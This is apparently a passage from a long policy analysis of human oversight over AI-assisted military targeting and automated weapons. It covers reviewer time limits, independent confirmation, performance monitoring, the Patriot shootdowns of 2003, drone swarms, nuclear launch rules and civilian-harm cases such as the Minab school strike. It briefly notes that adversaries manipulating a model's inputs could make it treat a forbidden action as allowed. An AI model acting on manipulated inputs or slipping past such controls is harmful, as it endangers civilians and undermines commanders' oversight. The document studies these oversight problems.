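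A five-second minimum would also have almost no effect on a queue of nominations. For 2,000 targets, it adds up to less than three hours of one person's time over four days. A more useful minimum would depend on the target, perhaps a minute for a ship at sea and half an hour for a building in a town. Even then, a law can't ensure that someone spends the required time reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts this, calling time necessary but insufficient, alongside training, good interface design and a culture in which people expect to question the machine.

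In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes a pause with a different default. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a fixed period and aborts if no authorisation arrives. This prevents strikes that nobody has looked at, which an ordinary human-on-the-loop system would carry out if its supervisor were distracted. However, some real launchers will escape while an officer is on another call, and the rule does nothing to correct an officer who looks and makes the wrong decision.

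### Confirmation from another source

More time mainly raises c, the chance of noticing a sign that is already there. Raising s requires new information. A bipartisan House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it becomes law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

An independent second source can catch many of the errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers with d = 0.3 let 35 errors through and a second source contradicts 60 percent of those, 14 remain. If the second source copied from the first, all 35 remain. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) credits US forces with improving their targeting processes in recent years to minimise civilian harm, including by relying on multiple intelligence sources and on teams that advise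 on the civilian environment.

But "non-AI" and "independent" are different requirements. The outdated entry for the Minab school reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's records. An analyst could have confirmed the target against those same records without using AI, and that might have satisfied the bill's rule, read literally. A recent photograph, a phone directory or the school's own website would have been a better check, whether a person or a program consulted it.

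The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If this comparison flagged 80 percent of the 50 errors in the example and 5 percent of the 950 correct nominations, reviewers would get about 88 flags, 40 of them for real errors. They could spend far longer on each flagged nomination than if they had to check all 1,000. But the other ten errors would not be flagged, and reviewers might take that as a sign that those targets were safe to approve.

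By September 2026, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, The Yeshiva World reported, citing Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a civilian use. Central Command has also added open-source intelligence and stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. These changes are sensible and address the problem directly. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so somebody has to fix the entry there or the next planner may start from the same mistake. If officials did bypass alerts before Minab, new alerts will help only if someone has to answer them before the target can go to the next stage.

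In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also call for more human review. They recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage, with logs that others can audit. Repeated review takes time, as the last row of the table of review times shows, and it adds little if each stage receives the same file. It would be more useful if the lawyer, the analyst and the commander each had to consult something the others had not.

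### Limits set before the target appears

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University think that final approval in any form comes too late. They write in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that by then algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that narrow the human's choice. They want programmers to build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights. In their model, the slow-changing parts of a system's behaviour represent lasting aims and policies, and the fast-changing ones reactions to events. A weighting function strengthens or dampens each part according to the mission and the acceptable risk.

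The idea is attractive because it influences the first decision as well as the last, but the mathematics is still closer to an analogy than a design. Annett and Giordano say they are working on it with fuzzy logic, a method for representing degrees between yes and no, but they don't show how to turn an order such as "protect the town's water supply" into a weight.

Santoro's version is easier to make concrete. Every rule for striking white vans trades missed threats against wrongful strikes, and Santoro wants senior people to settle that trade-off in advance. If a wrongful strike is F times as bad as a missed threat, minimising expected harm means striking only when the probability of a threat is above F/(F + 1). If F is 9, the threshold is 90 percent. Officers on different shifts would then apply the same standard, and investigators could ask who chose the value of F.

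A fixed threshold, if set badly, affects decisions about every van, whereas an operator's bad guess affects only one. The threshold is also useless if the software is right only 60 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. And the law of war doesn't let a commander justify a wrongful strike simply because the military gain is large enough, so the calculation can only be used within legal limits that someone has set separately.

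Simple constraints may be the most practical. A commander could order that no target within 100 metres of a building goes forward without an image from the past week. Oktenli would similarly vary the human role, so that a system might collect more sensor data on its own but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Oktenli also wants a mechanism outside the AI model to enforce these permissions, because an adversary who can manipulate the model's inputs may be able to make it treat a forbidden action as allowed. In the truck example, the 100-metre rule would stop the nomination until someone had obtained a recent image of the building, but it would fail if the building were missing from the map.

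### Monitoring the system's performance

Santoro would have operators stop second-guessing individual strikes during combat and instead watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as unusual outputs or a drift in the pattern of attacks. The soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises did something like this when they switched off a degraded algorithm.

Monitoring can detect a general decline in precision quite quickly. Suppose analysts thoroughly check a random sample of 50 nominations each day and raise an alarm if six or more are wrong. At a precision of 95 percent, they would raise a false alarm on about one day in 26. If precision fell to 85 percent because of snow or a new kind of decoy, they would raise the alarm on 78 percent of days. They would need good independent information on those 50 targets, but this is far more manageable than getting it for 1,000.

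The same sample would probably miss a single school among 1,000 nominations, because each nomination has a 5 percent chance of being picked. So monitoring can't replace a check of each target where civilians may be present, and Santoro's plan to reduce such checks looks risky for those targets. Monitoring works better for deciding how much checking the rest of the queue needs. Commands could also insert known errors into the queue during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch, which would measure d directly.

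Monitors need the authority to act on what they find. If a monitor finds a problem at 3 a.m. with 240 targets waiting, someone has to be able to stop the queue without first persuading the people who want it to move faster.

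## Weapons that fire without a further human decision, and the nuclear exception

A strike in a targeting queue waits until someone approves it, but air defence crews can set their systems to launch an interceptor unless someone stops it. The idea is decades old. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the Cold War air defence network SAGE could eventually send updates to the units that fired with nobody in between.

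### How Aegis and Patriot fire automatically

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares their modes. In Aegis's Auto SM mode, the software picks out threats and alerts the crew, who decide whether to fire. In Auto-Special, the software itself fires at anything that meets set parameters, and a sailor can only halt it. Patriot has similar semi-automatic and automatic modes. Switching from the first mode to the second therefore moves the last decision from a person to the software, with the same radar, missiles and crew.

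People decide beforehand by setting rules. An Aegis crew can switch on rules that label a radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, course and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Commanders also issue rules of engagement and airspace orders for the region. Anyone who writes a rule such as "fast, inbound, descending, no answer" has decided about every object that fits it, including ones they never thought of.

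NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says Aegis compresses the process from detection to engagement into seconds. A hypothetical attack shows why this speed matters. A ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 30 kilometres away, and the crew want to intercept it at least 9 kilometres from the ship. An interceptor averaging 900 metres a second takes 10 seconds to travel that far. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew have a minute to identify it and decide whether to fire. At 900 metres a second they have 13 seconds, and if ten such missiles arrive together, they have little more than a second for each.

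*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the logic of the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and when the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. By 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, CSET reports.

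### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly jets and killed three aircrew. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the jet's path, as it began to descend, matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.

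The battery's IFF query got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew saw little of the wider air picture. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds or less that Americans for Responsible Innovation gives. They fired, but if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

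A person made the last decision about the Tornado. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and almost nothing in front of them suggested that it was wrong.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the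 nonexistent missile and found a Navy F/A-18.

The last human decision was therefore an order from someone who didn't realise it was an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reported that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The 2017 account is more detailed, and if it is right, the system hit the jet without ever classifying it.

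US Patriot units fired on 11 tracks in that war. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly jets, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The units fired on about one in 20,500 of those flights. Because enemy missiles were so rare, even this low error rate made a large share of the engagements mistakes, as in the example of ten launchers among 1,000 trucks.

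The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are poor at monitoring a system that almost never needs them. A general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more missiles came, but Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission.

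In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles and shot one down after the captain decided to engage. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data link between ships and jets had been down for about three hours that evening, the IFF system was unreliable, and sailors believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Task & Purpose reported that the investigation blamed the captain's decision, which it found "neither reasonable nor prudent". The captain could have held fire, but the ship's information about nearby aircraft was wrong in much the same way as the Patriot battery's had been in 2003.

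### Missiles and drones that choose at the end of the flight

Attack weapons can also make the final choice of target. In one of the two kinds of "last mile" autonomy that Wood and colleagues describe, the weapon selects its target within limits that people set before launch. The US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, for example, can pick out a particular vessel from a group. If nobody can recall the missile, or nobody chooses to, the launch is the last human decision. A missile flying 300 kilometres at 250 metres a second would arrive after 20 minutes. In that time, a ferry doing 20 knots could travel about 12 kilometres, perhaps into the missile's search area.

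The other kind takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. Ukrainian companies developed it to counter Russian jamming, and one of them, TAF Drones, advertises a module that keeps the drone on course even if the target is moving. When the last human decision happens depends on what the software is allowed to do after the link fails. If the operator had already marked the covered truck from the earlier example, marking it was the last human decision, and the software only has to follow the truck. If the software is allowed to look for another truck after losing the first, the operator's last decision was to launch the drone with that permission.

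A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 33 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If the tarpaulin over the target blows off in that time and reveals drainage pipes, an operator can see them and cancel the attack only if the link to the drone is working. An unguided shell can't be called back after firing either, but the drone's software may still be choosing a target during the final run, which is new.

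Wood and colleagues think the concerns about these weapons are mostly about reliability and predictability. They cite a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 images, which would make less than ten hours of film. The count alone is a poor guide to how much the algorithm learned, because a model could learn more from ten hours of varied images than from a thousand hours of footage of one road.

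### Swarm Forge and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Swarms make it harder for a person to approve each attack. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Officials insisted that humans would stay in control, but experts expected people to move into supervisory roles as machines became faster (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

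The department now has a program called Swarm Forge, which Stanley called "semi-autonomous" in the May 2026 statement to Congress. He said his office was testing it with a team working on cheap drones and with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's organisation for autonomous weapons. His office also supports the group by analysing combat footage to identify enemy equipment and coordinate large swarms.

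Under Pentagon policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If Stanley meant the term in that sense, the last human decision is the operator's choice of targets. But a "group" could be three named launchers or every vehicle in a depot. Stanley did not tell Congress how specific the selection would be or whether the operator could change it during an attack.

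Suppose one person supervises 50 drones and each finds a target during a ten-minute raid. The supervisor would have 12 seconds to approve each target separately. If all 50 find targets within the same minute, the time falls to 1.2 seconds, and the supervisor can realistically approve only the raid as a whole. Adding supervisors would help, but they would need a link to every drone, and an enemy will try to jam those links.

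| Weapon or mode | What people set beforehand | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis Auto SM, Patriot semi-automatic | Rules for identifying and ranking threats | Order to fire at a particular track |
| Aegis Auto-Special, Patriot automatic | The same rules, plus the conditions for firing | Enabling automatic fire, unless someone halts an engagement |
| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile | Search area and type of target | Launch, unless someone can redirect the missile |
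| Drone that follows a marked target after losing its link | Which target to follow | Marking the target, or the last command before the link fails |
| Drone that may search for a new target after losing its link | Permitted area and types of target | Launch, or the last command before the link fails |
| Swarm Forge | Not public | Selection of targets or groups, if "semi-autonomous" has its usual meaning |

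Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that standard doesn't determine which row of the table a weapon belongs in. The Department of Defense also excludes mines from the directive, although a mine can explode years after being laid.

### From sensor warning to nuclear order

Nuclear launch is as short of time as missile defence, but the United States still requires a human decision. Policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the President, however little time is available, and nobody else has to agree.

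A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The US government does not publish a detailed timetable for its response, so the timetable below is invented. It covers the most rushed case, in which the President wants to launch US land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them.

| Minutes after enemy launch | What happens | What AI could influence |
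|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect heat from rocket engines | Whether the signal counts as a launch |
| 2–6 | Officers compare sensors and judge whether the attack is real | How confident they are, and how long they take |
| 6–10 | Officers reach the President and explain the options | Which facts and options the President hears first |
| 10–20 | The President decides | The quality of the information, and the time left |
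| 20–22 | The President proves their identity, and a command centre sends the order | Checks on the message |
| 22–26 | Crews verify the order and launch | Checks on the message |

In this example, the other steps take 16 minutes and leave the President ten to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes, which would leave no time to decide before it hit. The President could still wait, because US submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. But an adviser who fears losing the land-based missiles may press for an immediate answer.

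If AI cut the officers' assessment from four minutes to one, the President would have three more minutes to decide. AI could also influence the President's decision, because the President can't inspect the satellite data and has to rely on what the officers report.

Suppose a model detects 99.9 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 9 percent chance of being real. During a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 100, that chance rises to about 99 percent, even if the sensor data are identical. An officer who sees "99.9 percent" on a screen could easily mistake the model's detection rate for the probability that the attack is real.

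If a separate radar also detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm one time in 1,000, its confirmation would raise the 9 percent to about 99. As with a second source for a strike, the errors have to be independent, and they might not be if one AI model combines both feeds before anyone sees them. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and looked like a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. A future warning system would need to let officers make the same direct check.

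### What the nuclear texts cover

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", a non-binding opinion. In it, Congress says AI could strengthen the security of early warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of weapons. Congress also calls for particular care that AI does not increase the risk of someone compromising the country's most critical strategic assets.

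The second part, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This applies to "the functionality of weapons systems", "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

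The section's wording is weaker than some descriptions of it. The text uses "should", sets no penalty and withholds no funding, yet *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says the policy keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. The section's third safeguard covers carrying out the President's decision, so it would stop software from replacing the officers who turn the keys, but it doesn't directly address software used to warn the President that an attack is under way.

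Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made a political commitment a month earlier, when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). National security adviser Jake Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). The statement does not provide for inspections or define control. Sullivan also said neither country had seemed about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, as Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. That makes it easier to believe both sides meant it, but it also means the commitment required little change from them.

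The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. On 8 December, the committee released a text negotiated from the Senate and House bills (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The ban will become law only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the President signs.

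The committee's ban does not cover nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from that as well, in a separate bill on 2 June. Planners match warheads to targets years before a crisis and turn the results into options for the President, who might have ten minutes to choose among them. If software did the matching, it could determine which options exist. The ban's wording would allow this because no one is deciding whether to launch at the planning stage.

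### Should Congress ban AI from the launch decision?

The first argument for a ban is that engineers would have to train and test a launch system on simulations, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack on the United States. Patriot had been through operational tests and a war before 2003, and its criteria for identifying threats still matched a friendly jet. The Air Force could change the rules within days of that mistake, but there might be no opportunity to change anything after a mistaken nuclear launch.

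A ban would also be harder to undo than the current policy, because a President can revise internal guidance in secret but Congress would have to repeal a statute in public. US diplomats could point to the law when they ask China, Russia and others for similar commitments. If no one currently wants to automate the decision, a ban would require almost no change now, and it might be much harder to pass once a rival claims to have an automatic system.

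Opponents can reply that a ban on something nobody plans to do is symbolic. A more serious objection is that automatic retaliation might deter an enemy who thought it could kill the President and the other leaders before any order went out. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose, although by most accounts people in a bunker still had to send the final order. The United States already gets much of the same deterrence from its line of succession and from submarines that can survive a first strike, without the risk that software will mistake an earthquake or a cyberattack for the death of the government.

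Another objection is that it is hard to define what a ban would cover. A cautious lawyer might read a broad ban as covering the software that assesses warnings, and block a tool that would have given the President three more minutes. Under a narrow reading, a model could recommend an immediate launch as long as the President gave the order. Congress could reduce this problem by stating that AI may analyse warnings but may not recommend or order a launch. Officers would still have to decide whether the words "ten minutes remain" in a briefing amount to a recommendation.

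Gillibrand's wider ban has a stronger argument against it, because AI might make some nuclear plans less destructive. Section 1638 itself mentions more efficient planning as a way to reduce the risk of collateral damage. Planners could use a model to find that a smaller warhead would destroy a bunker as reliably as a larger one and kill far fewer people nearby. But the model could also make a large strike look more precise than it would be, which would make the strike easier to order. Requiring people to check the model's assumptions and build some options without it would keep part of the benefit. Planners have time for this because they do the work long before any warning of an attack.

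The ban on AI making launch decisions seems worth having, since its drawbacks are small and the error it guards against is irreversible. But it covers the step that is least likely to change soon. A rule for early warning would probably do more, such as requiring that data from at least two sensors reach the duty officers without passing through the same AI model. The systems are secret, so outsiders could not easily check whether the military followed such a rule, and Congress would have to give the job to inspectors with the right clearances.

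## Civilian harm in US operations that used AI

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, investigators published enough for outsiders to see what the software got wrong and how the crews responded. The US military has released nothing comparable about any recent strike in which it used AI. Civilians have died in several such operations, but the deaths alone don't show that AI caused an error, because people using older methods might have made the same mistakes. Determining whether AI was at fault requires knowing what the software contributed to each strike.

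### Somalia before and after Maven

One of the few comparisons of outcomes comes from Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept. In November, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's computer vision arrived there. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from the first two.

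| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for some 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, for which the evidence is weaker. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap of that size would still appear by chance roughly one time in four.

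The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI. But one would also expect Maven to lead to more strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. The numbers are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show whether AI contributed to the increase.

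December 2017 isn't a reliable starting date either, because special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so some of the later strikes probably didn't involve it. The early models were poor. According to Manson's book, their accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. They should have done better in Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. His remark shows a worrying attitude to risk, but it isn't evidence that a bad detection killed anyone.

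The result also depends on whose records one uses. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia, a woman and a child who died near El Buur in April 2018. By that count, there were no civilian casualties before Maven and two after. But The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which the command had tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 alone that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The Intercept (2023) later published the Pentagon's inquiry into the El Buur strike, but there is no public evidence that Maven played a part in that strike.

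Shabibi acknowledges that AI's role in civilian harm is almost impossible to establish without knowing which strikes used AI. The article's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is easier to defend than what its headline suggests. Repeating the comparison with today's software would be even harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by 1 December, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments last year.

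### A vehicle in Barisha and a student in Iraq

The link between the software and the harm is much closer in a case from October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, and had focused most of their surveillance on it. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying a farm labourer named Barakat and two of his friends home from an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. Shabibi reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

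If people really had missed the vehicle, the attack probably would not have happened without the software. The model correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of its accuracy would count Barisha as a success. But someone still had to judge whether the people inside were a threat, and on this account the commander did so in the middle of a raid.

In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of US strikes on Iraq and Syria early that month. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as its security forces.

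Reports at the time said up to three civilians had died. In a late 2024 report, the Pentagon judged it "more likely than not" that two had, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. In a review released quietly in the summer of 2025, the department accepted one casualty and said officials had contacted the family. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student.

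Al-Rawi may therefore be the first civilian whose death the US military has acknowledged in strikes that it also said used AI. But Moore had described the strikes as a group, and The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reported that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used in particular ones. A model may have found the target near al-Rawi, or analysts may have had it on file for years. The answer suggests that the command either kept no record of which strikes used AI or did not search for one.

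### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children. Iranian authorities put the first strikes in the area at roughly 10:45, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

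Airwars has the best-documented death toll. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported in July that the group had identified 157 people killed, after months of checking open sources. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. Airwars puts the full toll at 157 to 168 killed and 95 to 111 injured.

Iranian figures are less consistent. Authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. State media has given the total as 168, but has also reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182. The government shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, so outsiders could not check these numbers. The Airwars count requires less trust in the Iranian government because it is a list of people, and Human Rights Watch had matched some victims' names to information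 on body bags and caskets.

Less than two weeks after the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command officers had created the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. An official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry seemed to show that the US had carried out the strike, and the paper said the mistake probably came from an intelligence error on the target list. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not formally published the finding. In late June Trump said, "I don't think it was us," but in July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been responsible.

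The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images show that a wall or fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from as early as 2017. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst's 2019 note about the site went unseen partly because the military's systems did not exchange information. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

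Sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war when they reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence. Target developers could still have been unaware of the school, as claimed, if the alerts showed that the intelligence was old but not what had changed.

### What officials have said about AI's role

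The campaign certainly used AI. Senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify the top-priority targets and choose the weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. The Pentagon has not published findings that answer the question.

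On the reported facts, AI probably did not create the original error. The database entry described the site as it was before the wall was built, which happened by 2016 at the latest, and Project Maven began in 2017. But software could still have ranked the old entry highly and put it on the list for the first day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that media reports citing US officials have blamed over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. The claim about AI is difficult to weigh without knowing what anyone relied on the software to do.

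A Lawfare article argued that the fault lay in the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets, not in its use of AI. That fits the evidence about the database, but the process and the software may be hard to separate. Commanders who can handle 1,000 targets on the first day have a reason to want a list of 1,000. With a shorter list, the school might have been left off or checked more closely. It might still have been hit, because the Guard's navy was a top target. Only the planning records could show which is more likely.

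### An investigation without a published result

OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the military opened a formal investigation in March, and that officials expected it to take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. Lawmakers say the general leading it, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a first version in April. On 19 May the head of the command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)).

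The report on the Iran school strike did not reach the public that summer. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon still had not released the report by 26 November, according to O'Connor. By comparison, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

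Military analysts usually assess a noteworthy strike in three stages, and in the third they review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They finished the first two within a week, but commanders had not ordered the third by early July, Cohen reported. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that years-old failures had caused the delay since April. Cohen's other sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interview findings. If they are right, officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

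### Where someone could have stopped the strike

| Step | What reportedly happened | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the target's file | The entry still described a naval facility | Software that compared new images with the entry, or delivery of the 2019 note |
| Updating the no-strike list | The list was out of date, and staff cuts halted work on it | A person adding the school |
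| Revalidating the target | The site kept passing | A recent photograph or a web search |
| Building the strike list | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | A rule that held the target until someone checked it |
| Setting coordinates | Officers used the outdated data | A fresh look at the building and who used it |
| Final approval | Not public | A display of how old the intelligence was |
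| Launch | The missile hit while children were waiting for their parents | Live video of the schoolyard, and someone with authority to abort |

Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that colleagues already knew the no-strike list was out of date. He said cuts to the centre under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped its work on the list. A PBS NewsHour report carried by WHYY described cuts of 90 percent at the centre and two-thirds at the Middle East command. Politico reported a larger cut at the command, from ten people to one. A fully staffed centre might not have reached this school before February, but it would have had a better chance.

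The strike list seems to have been the best place to stop the error. Earlier, someone had to notice a change at one site among thousands. By the time commanders were building the list, software had reportedly warned them that the intelligence was old, but people had overridden the warning. If half of 1,000 first-day targets carried such a warning and each took an hour to re-verify, fifty analysts could finish in ten hours, and they could do most of the work before the war. The school would have been one of the easier targets to re-verify because it had its own website.

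Human Rights Watch points out that the customary laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Commanders could argue that re-verifying every old entry was not feasible when surprise was important. That argument is weaker for a fixed building whose file they had held for years, because they could have struck it a day later.

### Could better identification save civilians?

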